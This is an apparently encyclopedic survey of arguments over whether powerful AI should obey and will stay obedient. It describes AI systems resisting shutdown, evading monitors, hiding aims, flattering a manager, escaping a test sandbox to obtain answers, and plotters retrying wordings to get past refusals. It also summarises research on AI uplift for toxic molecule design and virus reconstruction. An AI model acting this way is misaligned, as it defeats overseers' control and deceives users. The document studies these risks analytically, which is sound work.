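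Automation makes the plot about 22,000 times as likely to succeed in the first row and between three and four times as likely in the second. It makes no difference in the third. Real plotters also choose recruits they expect to be loyal and replace some of those who refuse, which weakens the human check further. But a person who refuses may warn the authorities, and a leader who expects refusals may never try. The calculation leaves out both effects, so it supports the claim that obedient machines would weaken a check on power, but not any particular estimate of how much.

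A coup could happen without any order that looks like treason to everyone who hears it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a period of rising tension. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority if they conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations. Partial automation could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

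Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its systems to build a successor that appears to serve the army but answers to him. The successor would have a goal hidden from the generals even though it was perfectly obedient to the company's head. The third concern is exclusive access, where a few officials or executives have much better AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy than everyone else.

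They do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because armies and governments will come under pressure to make the systems follow the law. They also say all three dangers require AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025, and that good precautions could make the risk very low.

People who plot a coup with AI might be wrong to think it is loyal to them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a person who uses AI to seize power must trust it with that power and has few people left to supervise it. Forethought likewise suggests that such a coup might succeed only until the AI took over for itself. A leader who automates his army may therefore remove the people who could restrain the AI as well as him.

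### Machines that refuse

If the danger comes from replacing people who might refuse, one answer is to build machines that refuse too. Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. The company observes that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

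This answers Friederich by rejecting his first premise. Anyone who gives this answer accepts that pure obedience would be dangerous in a powerful machine, because a system that refuses is no longer purely obedient. If a model refuses a user because its developer trained it to, it is still obeying the developer, and Friederich's argument applies to that obedience instead. Anthropic tries to avoid this by including itself among those Claude should refuse. But it also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight. Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or resist retraining. The company's leaders could therefore try to train the refusals away, and other people at the company would have to stop them. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, not some that it trains for specialised uses.

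Ninety-five copies of the same AI model, given the same order, come closer to making a single decision than ninety-five officers would, even if the officers influence each other. If the model reliably refuses, a plotter loses all the copies at once, but wording that gets past the refusal on one copy will probably work on every copy. A plotter can also try again after a refusal, with less risk than if he had approached a colonel. If a model refuses nine times in ten and each new wording counts as an independent attempt, the chance of getting through at least once in twenty attempts is about 88 per cent. Developers can log requests and have people review them, as Forethought recommends, but that again relies on people who are willing to act on what they find.

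In their 2025 paper *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the narrower proposal that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. They call an agent without this limit an AI henchman. Like human employees, AI agents would have legal duties that their employer cannot cancel, but they would not be treated as people with rights. The proposal has an advantage over a general instruction to be good because legislatures and courts have already worked out much of what the law requires.

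A law-following system still has to decide what the law is. Forethought also recommends training AI to follow the law, and describes how difficult this could become. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may disagree about which orders are legal. If the system always deferred to a committee of judges, those judges could use it to stage a coup. If it interpreted the text itself, it might act on a loophole that no sensible person would accept. Some steps towards a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into a new model, may not be illegal, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law first. Law-following is therefore a better defence against a sudden coup than against a government that gradually changes the law to remove the limits on its power.

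Both proposals make an assistant somewhat less useful. If it refuses too readily, it will turn down legitimate work, because searching for a security flaw to fix looks much like searching for one to exploit. Both also require the system to judge when its operator has gone too far, and it could judge wrongly.

### An obedient AGI for everyone

To prevent a coup, Forethought wants several independent parties to have access to the most advanced AI. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, worries instead that too many people will have it. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he predicts that the first AGIs will follow instructions, because that looks easier to build than good values and because the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average.

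He doubts that the first owners of obedient AGI would carry out a pivotal act, an action that stops anybody else from building AGI. They would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then monitor the world for new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war. So more and more people would own obedient AGIs that can improve themselves, and eventually one owner would tell their AGI to hide, make itself more intelligent and take over.

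The calculation is similar to Friederich's, but with owners instead of years. Suppose each owner has a one in a thousand chance of giving that order in any year, independently of the others. With nine owners, the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, the chance that at least one gives it in a year is just under 1 per cent. With a thousand owners, it is about 63 per cent. Herd thinks humanity could survive, though not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled a handful of AGIs.

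Herd compares the owners of obedient AIs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others whatever they do, although all of them would do better by cooperating. There is no second round in which to punish a traitor. The comparison is doubtful for most owners, who would presumably rather live in peace than attack first and rule what is left. For them, attacking makes sense only if they expect somebody else to attack. Inspections and credible promises could help prevent attacks by reducing that fear, which would not work in a true prisoner's dilemma. But Herd's argument requires only one owner who prefers to attack, and the more owners there are, the more likely it is that one of them does.

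In the comments, one reader pointed out a tension between Herd's claims that the first attacker wins for good and that a pivotal act is too hard. To win for good, the attacker would have to stop everyone else from building AGI, which is itself a pivotal act. Herd replied that an act can be possible and still be difficult and bloody, and that cautious owners might put it off until someone worse went first. Another reader doubted that attack has such an advantage over defence in most fields, though he thought it might in biotechnology. A third expected the AGIs to warn their owners that a fight would end in disaster. Such a warning would help with frightened owners, but an obedient system would presumably carry on if its owner repeated the order.

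Refusal training helps here only if the owners cannot remove it. One commenter observed that people can easily turn an openly available model with good values into one that just follows orders, without making it much less capable. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for not relying on refusals. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email could be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model. Email providers can filter suspicious messages, banks can check unusual payments, and software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers do.

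These defences would work even if the model obeyed every instruction, so this reply, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't require AI to disobey anyone. On this view, people will get harmful help from AI, and the aim is to limit what they can do with it. The reply also depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view that AI will spread through society over decades, at the speed at which organisations can change, and that a system's intelligence is distinct from the power its surroundings allow it. If they are right, Friederich's second premise fails, because having a cleverer assistant would not by itself make anyone a dictator. Herd instead assumes an AGI that improves itself in secret and invents weapons its rivals have never seen. Defences designed for past attacks would help little in his scenario, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether such a scenario could happen at all.

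The proposed precautions also partly conflict, because restricting access to AI makes a coup easier, while widening it makes it more likely that somebody reckless has a dangerous system. Forethought suggests controlling each ability differently. It would share AI for political strategy widely, give hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, and have several public bodies supervise military research. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the abilities can be separated, and a general-purpose system good enough to count as AGI might have all of them.

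Herd ends by hoping that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will be frightened into cooperating. They would declare a moratorium on building more, share the benefits to win other governments over, and then use their obedient systems to work out how to build one that acts on good values instead of obeying instructions.

### When every instruction is reasonable

Some readers of Herd's post thought a quiet loss of control was more likely than a war. Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed this idea in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Such a loss of control could happen without a dictator or a reckless owner.

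Suppose a newspaper tells an AI system to cut costs, and the system takes over most of the reporting. A city tells its AI system to process benefit claims faster, and the system stops passing difficult cases to a clerk. A defence ministry wants shorter response times and removes the officer who confirmed each decision. Each system does what its operator wants, and each operator has a good reason, often that a rival has already done the same. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise the argument that competition and coordination failures drive this process until the systems that run society no longer respond to human feedback.

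Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Forethought makes a related comparison with the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to become less accountable to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might also become less accountable. Citizens could still vote and strike, but strikes have less effect when machines can do the work.

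Refusal training and law-following offer little protection against this, since a request to process claims faster contains nothing a machine ought to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reply. They expect change to be slow enough for people to notice it, and they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising and controlling AI. Firms that give up control carelessly will often lose money, and regulators can require a human decision where it matters. They also say that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy become more important than sudden catastrophes. They therefore accept much of the worry about where these pressures lead, but reject the idea that people will be helpless to resist them.

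Obedience would even be an advantage here, because operators could tell the systems to hand decisions back. The city, for example, could have its benefits software send difficult cases back to a clerk. It would be harder to get enough operators to do this at the same time. A newspaper that rehires its reporters while its competitors do not may go out of business, and a defence ministry will be reluctant to slow its responses unless rival countries slow theirs.

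## Arguments that capable AI will not reliably stay obedient

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, doubt that anybody will ever have the kind of powerful, obedient machine that Friederich's dictator and Herd's reckless owner have. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, without designing its aims, and that nobody can read its aims from the numbers. They expect that an AI far more capable than people, if built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone, and that it would not need to be conscious or hate anyone to do so.

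Joseph Carlsmith defends a less confident version of this view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He breaks the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could do with power over people.
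2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
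6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. Readers can disagree about any of the six claims in the argument. A reader who gave each claim a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 26 per cent. The dispute about obedience mostly concerns claims 3 and 4.

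Carlsmith counts unintended behaviour as misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives, not from a lack of skill. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation. Greater ability would make the theft harder to detect, even though it would improve the presentation.

Writers who hold this view give three main reasons why a system trained to follow instructions might do something else. The instruction may leave something out, training may produce the wrong aim, and almost any aim may give the system a reason to resist control.

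### What the instruction leaves out

A specification failure can happen no matter how carefully someone words an instruction. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, borrow an example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, but the water turns out to be in the cells of the eggplant, so the answer is true but useless. Someone who asks a friend for coffee does not tell the friend not to snatch a cup from a stranger, and nobody could list every such exclusion. The friend guesses what a reasonable person would mean, or asks.

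AI agents have to fill the same gaps. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) mentions an agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a far worse case imagined by Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

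Schneier and Raghavan propose a measure of the gap between what a user asked for and what the system did, called the genie coefficient after the Gini coefficient that economists use to measure inequality. It would count two kinds of failure. A system can misread the request, as when it buys a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. It can also deliver what the user wanted but do damage in the process, as when it hacks an airline to book a seat on a sold-out flight. The measure would not count ordinary mistakes, such as supplying the wrong quarter's sales figures.

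The genie coefficient is still a proposal, without a formula or measured values, but Schneier and Raghavan describe how to test for it. Testers would put an agent in a sealed copy of a real system, give it tools it could misuse, and include some tasks it could not complete honestly. They would run the same model with more and less freedom to act, because the software around a model determines much of what it can do. They would weight failures by harm, so that hacking one airline counted for more than ordering ten wrong coffees. They would also have to penalize an agent that avoided trouble by refusing every task or asking endless questions. People would have to judge how a reasonable person would have understood each request.

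The hope is that companies will compete for good scores on the benchmark. One reader of the companion essay, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), found this ironic, because it addresses AI systems that pursue a goal too hard by giving companies another goal to pursue. The reader still thought it might be worth doing, because a few experts can think more carefully about one benchmark than millions of users do about the tasks they give AI.

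Developers can also leave things out when they choose what to reward in training. Carlsmith calls what they reward a proxy, because it usually accompanies what they want but can occur without it. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to race a boat by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rewarded a simulated hand for grasping an object, and it learned to move so that it only appeared to them to be grasping. Both problems are easy to fix once somebody notices them. But people want advanced AI partly because it finds solutions they would not think of, which also makes it hard to foresee how a system will satisfy a proxy.

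Thorstad replies that such examples involve simple systems whose designers had to turn a goal into a formula, whereas language models understand a good deal about what people mean. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

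A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do with a laboratory. But Thorstad is right that the literal-minded genie, which does harm because it has no idea what people want, is a poor model of current AI. Carlsmith's argument does not rely on that model, since he expects capable systems to understand what their developers want and thinks the difficulty is making them pursue it. Schneier and Raghavan mention a test in which AI systems under pressure used tools that they had explicit orders not to use, so a gap in the instructions cannot explain why they disobeyed.

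### Aims that training did not intend

Carlsmith argues that even if developers found a perfect proxy, which rewards exactly the behaviour they want, the system could still end up with a different aim. Training searches among possible systems and keeps those that perform well, and systems with different aims can perform equally well during training. Similarly, one purchase by Karnofsky's shopping assistant could not show whether it aimed for a good television or a satisfied customer.

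Thorstad describes two experiments in which agents learned behavior in training that had unintended results in new surroundings. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value collecting the keys as well. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, so it chopped as fast as it could. It kept doing this in new surroundings and destroyed the forest.

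Something similar could happen to an assistant that learns from people's ratings. In training, following the instruction nearly always pleases the user and earns a high score too. But a manager might ask for an honest sales forecast and be happier with a flattering one. An assistant that had learned to please would give the flattering forecast, and the manager might go on thinking it obedient for years.

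Thorstad accepts that some misalignment of this kind will occur, but doubts that it will be bad enough to support the argument for catastrophe. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that loss. Thorstad expects broad training to make such errors rarer, because a model trained on text about nearly every subject is unlikely to confuse keys with chests. He says that no known example comes close to the degree of error the argument needs.

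The last claim offers limited reassurance, because Thorstad also grants that misaligned aims are hard to detect. Researchers can only partly interpret a large model's internal workings, and a system with bad aims might have a reason to hide them. Broad training also helps most in situations that resemble it. Developers can write exercises that give a system a chance to seize control of a company's computers, but these differ from real opportunities, and a capable system might notice the difference.

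Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if it would never act on problematic objectives, whatever information it received, and practically aligned if it doesn't act on them in the situations it actually meets. The owner of the key-collecting agent could make it practically aligned by using it only where keys are scarce. Much safe technology works this way, but the owner has to know which situations to avoid.

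### Why a task can be a reason to resist shutdown

Instrumental convergence implies that even a machine that only calculates pi, an example from MIRI, may have a reason to resist control. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom claims that some things would improve an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Carlsmith's examples are gaining resources, continuing to operate, keeping the same goals, becoming more capable and developing technology.

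In an OpenAI experiment, two teams of simple AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith treats this as a rudimentary example of an AI system discovering that resources are useful.

The reasoning depends on a comparison. An agent that maximises expected value favours one action over another if the first has the higher expected value under its objective, meaning the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up. Suppose an agent is running a long calculation, and finishing it is worth V. If the agent leaves its off switch alone, it has a 0.90 chance of finishing, since the operators might stop it. If it disables the switch, the chance is 0.98. (These numbers are invented.)

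Leave the switch alone: 0.90 × V

Disable the switch: 0.98 × V

An agent that values only the calculation will disable the switch. Suppose its objective also includes a penalty, c, for tampering. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.98V − c. If c is greater than 0.08V, this is less than the 0.90V from leaving the switch alone, so the agent leaves it alone, even though its task and intelligence haven't changed.

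The penalty has to grow with the value of the task. A penalty of 5 is enough for a task worth 50, because 0.08 × 50 is 4, but not for a task worth 100, because 0.08 × 100 is 8. A developer who tested the agent on low-value tasks might conclude that it accepted shutdown, and then find that it did not on a more valuable task.

Monitoring can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose the agent's only goal is its calculation, but the operators might catch it tampering and would then stop it permanently. Tampering becomes the worse choice once the chance of getting caught is above about 8 per cent. While the monitoring is good, this agent behaves exactly like one that respects the switch. It would stop doing so if the monitoring lapsed or if the agent became clever enough to evade it.

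The argument from instrumental convergence does not show that every capable system will resist shutdown. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends electricity only to town A, but never considers plans that involve gaining power over people. Developers punish power-seeking when they see it, which might produce systems that do not consider it. He suspects that this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would understand the world well enough to see that gaining power would help, but would have to keep ignoring that fact.

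People are an awkward test of the thesis because scruples, effort and risk all hold them back. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith observes that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. It is hard to tell how much of people's restraint comes from scruples until the effort and risk disappear, as they might for an AI much more capable than its overseers.

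### What Turner and colleagues proved

LeCun and Zador had argued that AI would lack a survival instinct because it did not go through natural selection. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues showed mathematically that an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without such an instinct.

They use a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a list of states, moves that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Thorstad gives their definition of the power an agent has in state s:

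Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward an optimal policy would collect starting from s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has a lot of power in a state from which it could do well at many different goals.

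Suppose two moves lead to separate parts of the world, and the futures open after one include a copy of the futures open after the other, apart from the names of the states. The move that keeps more options open then tends to be optimal, in the sense that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

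For example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk down a corridor to one of three rooms and stay there. These four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the robot is designed only to maximise its long-run reward. Being switched off has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so staying on is the best policy in the other 18, or three-quarters. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proves that at least three-quarters of the reward orders favour avoiding shutdown in a slightly more complicated toy world. It also suggests that dying immediately in the video game Pac-Man would be best under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

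These results concern optimal policies, and trained systems are not optimal. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses optimal policies as a stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and covers learned policies in a separate chapter. A trained system's goal may also differ from the reward used to train it.

Thorstad's main objection is that developers do not choose reward functions by shuffling them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her. One could swap those two values, or add blackmail and murder to the list until nearly every shuffle favoured a crime, but this would not make him any more likely to commit one. If training gives a system a fair grasp of what people want, most of the shuffled reward functions were never likely outcomes, but the theorem cannot establish whether training does this.

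Thorstad also shows that the counting can give absurd results. He replaces the robot's switched-off state with a thousand extra rooms, which he calls Dreamland, where the robot can only count sheep. If the robot can stay in any of the 1,003 rooms, a sheep room comes first in 1,000 out of every 1,003 possible rankings of the rooms. Either developers could make nearly any AI harmless by offering it Dreamland, or a sensible robot would value the sheep rooms equally because they are all alike. The second answer is obviously better, but it relies on what the robot values rather than on a count of states.

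The theorem also does not predict a takeover. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Power in their sense would be just as useful to an agent with a benevolent goal, such as saving whales.

### Whether power is worth the trouble

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than people usually defend. Power would plausibly help with many goals, but it is less clear that agents with those goals will pursue it, and less clear still that they will pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. He finds that the best-known arguments support only the weaker claims.

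Nathaniel Sharadin questions whether extreme power is useful. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his argument, whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternatives, and seizing enormous power does not generally promote a goal better than acquiring a moderate amount. For example, an AI that has to run a profitable bakery needs flour and customers, and conquering the country would add costs and risks without increasing sales much.

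Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides might be small for an AI far more capable than everyone else, and that some goals, such as "maximise pleasure", have no natural stopping point, unlike "have fun tonight". Companies have commercial reasons to build agents with open-ended goals. They add that an agent can use several means at once. Drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they also see doctors. The reply is strong for an AI told to make as much money as possible. In the baker's case, it depends on the assumption that "profitable" became "as profitable as possible".

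Dmitri Gallow accepts that superintelligent agents might tend to keep their options open. But in Thorstad's summary, he denies that this gives them a reason to disempower people, because doing so might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also argues that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a troubling way without assuming more about what it wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that he mostly considers single decisions, while they expect the dangerous cases to involve a sequence of decisions in which gaining resources early helps with every later step. Their point is fair, but they still need to say what the agent wants.

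A different objection is that AI may not maximise anything. Training might instead produce a bundle of habits triggered by different situations, much as people brake at a red light without thinking about their life goals. Such a system would have no single objective on which to base the shutdown calculation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that any system worth calling AGI would be able to plan, and that a planner would notice when power was useful. Even without planning, training selects habits that work, and some of those involve gaining control. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, could have learned to lock up the ramps without planning to do so. But locking ramps out of habit is far simpler than planning to outwit the people who could switch the system off.

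Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument from instrumental convergence is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

### Models that do what people ask

Matthew Barnett thinks the evidence so far should make people more optimistic. He argued that GPT-4 and similar models did three things people had expected to be difficult: they let users shut them down, did not pursue long-term goals unless developers trained them to, and carried out people's intended instructions rather than merely understanding them. He claimed that alignment now looked easier than many writers had feared, but not that it was solved for all future systems.

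Bostrom had partly anticipated this argument. In *Superintelligence*, he described a period in which AI systems become safer as they become smarter, and people conclude that the trend will continue. The trend could then reverse even if the systems had not been pretending. An AI that aims to make its sponsor happy might serve him well for years because it knows no other way to achieve that aim, until it becomes clever enough to do so by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain.

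This reply makes the theory hard to test. If both sides expect weak systems to behave well, observing good behaviour does little to decide between them. Bad behaviour would be more informative, and Barnett made a prediction about it. He expected models to act much more independently within a few years and to remain about as easy to correct. Companies have since given their models far more independence.

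In late 2026, SE Gyges still thought things were going well, writing in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that AI "pretty much does what people tell it to do", gets better at working out what they mean as it gets smarter, and usually goes wrong because the instructions were bad. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its isolated environment and into another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. Gyges says people had told it to hack and it hacked the wrong thing, "which is a reasonable mistake". Schneier and Raghavan conclude the opposite, that "the instructions were fine".

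The two accounts suggest different remedies, because better instructions won't fix the problem if the instructions were already adequate. Schneier and Raghavan have the stronger argument. OpenAI had cut the model off from the internet, and a person taking the same test would have understood from this that other companies were off limits. But Gyges is right that the model was doing a version of its assigned task, so the break-in is weak evidence that it had an alien aim. The two sides also disagree less about the future than this suggests, since Schneier and Raghavan expect AI to get better at respecting what people mean, as it has got better at resisting attempts to trick it.

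Gyges also points out that people can unplug any AI they dislike, because current systems depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs. This is a strong point about a system that an operator is watching, but the shutdown calculation concerns a system that can affect whether anyone unplugs it, for example by copying itself elsewhere first.

### Obedience as the easier target

Herd argues that obedience is easier to build into an AGI than good values because developers would not have to solve ethics before switching it on. They could also correct it, tell it to stop, and order it to be honest about its own flaws. Herd compares the ideal system to a good employee who checks before carrying out a big plan. If the boss wants higher sales of one product, such an employee does not get them by ruining the sales of another.

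In a later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he lists four problems with his own proposal. One is that many people would own obedient machines, which is an objection to obedience itself. The other three are about whether the machines would obey.

If training teaches a system to fulfil the last instruction it received, the system has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it a new one. For example, a machine sent to fetch coffee will fail if somebody tells it to do something else first. Herd suggests making the next instruction more important than the present one, but then the system has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it could not receive instructions afterwards. He would therefore have the system rank shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out its task third. When the system weighs whether to resist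 shutdown, a strict ranking acts like a penalty that no task is valuable enough to outweigh. Herd says that this feels like "a clumsy hack", though he notes that current models handle several priorities fairly well.

The system must also identify whom to obey. Its owner might die, several owners might disagree, or someone might impersonate one of them. Users keep getting past models' refusals, so Herd also worries that training a system more heavily to follow instructions would make it more likely to follow a stranger's.

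No company trains AI for obedience alone. Developers train models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and these aims can conflict. Herd expects future systems to remember their own conclusions about how to interpret their goals, which could shift the balance among these aims after training ends. One reader replied that refusals are too crude, and that a system will have to weigh the effects on other people for itself. The system would then need good values, which obedience was supposed to make unnecessary.

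Herd concludes that instruction-following is harder than he used to think but still probably easier than giving an AI good values. He says current models rarely disobey, but even one failure in a thousand would be far too many. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out ten thousand instructions a day would see ten daily failures. He also mostly sets aside the possibility that training fails to make instruction-following the system's strongest aim. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will happen, so they would not be persuaded even if every problem on his list had a solution.

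### Aims that nobody chose

A specification failure does not require a hidden goal. The agent that cancelled other people's gym reservations was pursuing its user's aim, which was clear from the request. The failure was in its method, which the user had not thought to forbid.

A learned aim that differs from the intended one is the system's own goal, because no instruction supplied it and no developer chose it. Such a goal can be visible, as it was in the agent that collected keys. But if an assistant had learned to please its manager, that goal could stay hidden as long as pleasing him and obeying him required the same actions.

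Instrumental convergence adds aims that nobody chose to any aim a system already has, even one its user gave it. The agent that disables its off switch stays on only to finish its calculation. Arthur Samuel called such an aim a subsidiary intention, and he was right that it derives from an instruction, but the person who gave the instruction might be horrified by it. The aim need not start out as a secret, but an operator who learned of it would stop the agent at once, so an agent that planned well enough to resist shutdown would also have a reason not to mention it.

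## Experiments on what people can do with a compliant AI

In a well-known demonstration from 2022, a computer program with no hidden aims did what its users asked. Drug companies use AI to propose new molecules and score them, and the score normally counts predicted toxicity against a molecule. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that when researchers reversed this part of the score, the program took less than six hours to propose tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be toxic. The project began as a thought experiment about deliberately optimising for harm, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

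Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, therefore treats the result as evidence of how easily people can redirect such a program, not of how toxic its suggestions were. The demonstration also had no comparison with chemists working without the program, so it can't show how much the program helped.

### Measuring uplift

To measure uplift, researchers give the same task to people with AI and to similar people without it. The result depends heavily on what the second group may use instead. In a hypothetical example, 10 in 100 beginners can solve a problem with no help, 40 can with the ordinary internet, and 50 can with the internet and a chatbot. The chatbot's users succeed five times as often as people with no help, but only 1.25 times as often as those with only the internet. They would do no better than people using an equally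 good rival chatbot.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison of this last kind. In a trial with 20 people, the developer tested whether its AI model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The difference was not statistically significant, and the developer concluded that neither model offered material uplift. The comparison alone cannot support that conclusion, because two models that both helped a great deal would also score alike. It is better suited to testing whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models that people can already use.

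*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compared how well novices did with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and with only the internet. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, from eight sets relevant to biosecurity. Ten novices alternated between the two conditions, while the other 47 each worked under one. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

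Experts had attempted four of the eight sets using only the internet, and novices with AI beat them on three. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may explain some of the gap. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. The uplift therefore depends on how well people use a model as well as on the model itself, and it could grow with practice even if the model stayed the same. The models' safeguards made little difference, since about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve both research and weapons.

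Other trials have produced different figures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial by Anthropic in which 30 experts gained no significant uplift, and a later one in which the uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. Better models may account for some of the difference, but the trials also differed in their participants and tasks.

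### Novices in a laboratory

Someone who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the largest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training and a well-equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the tasks.

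The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the work did not know each participant's group.

The researchers' main measure, chosen before the trial began, was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. This difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

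The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

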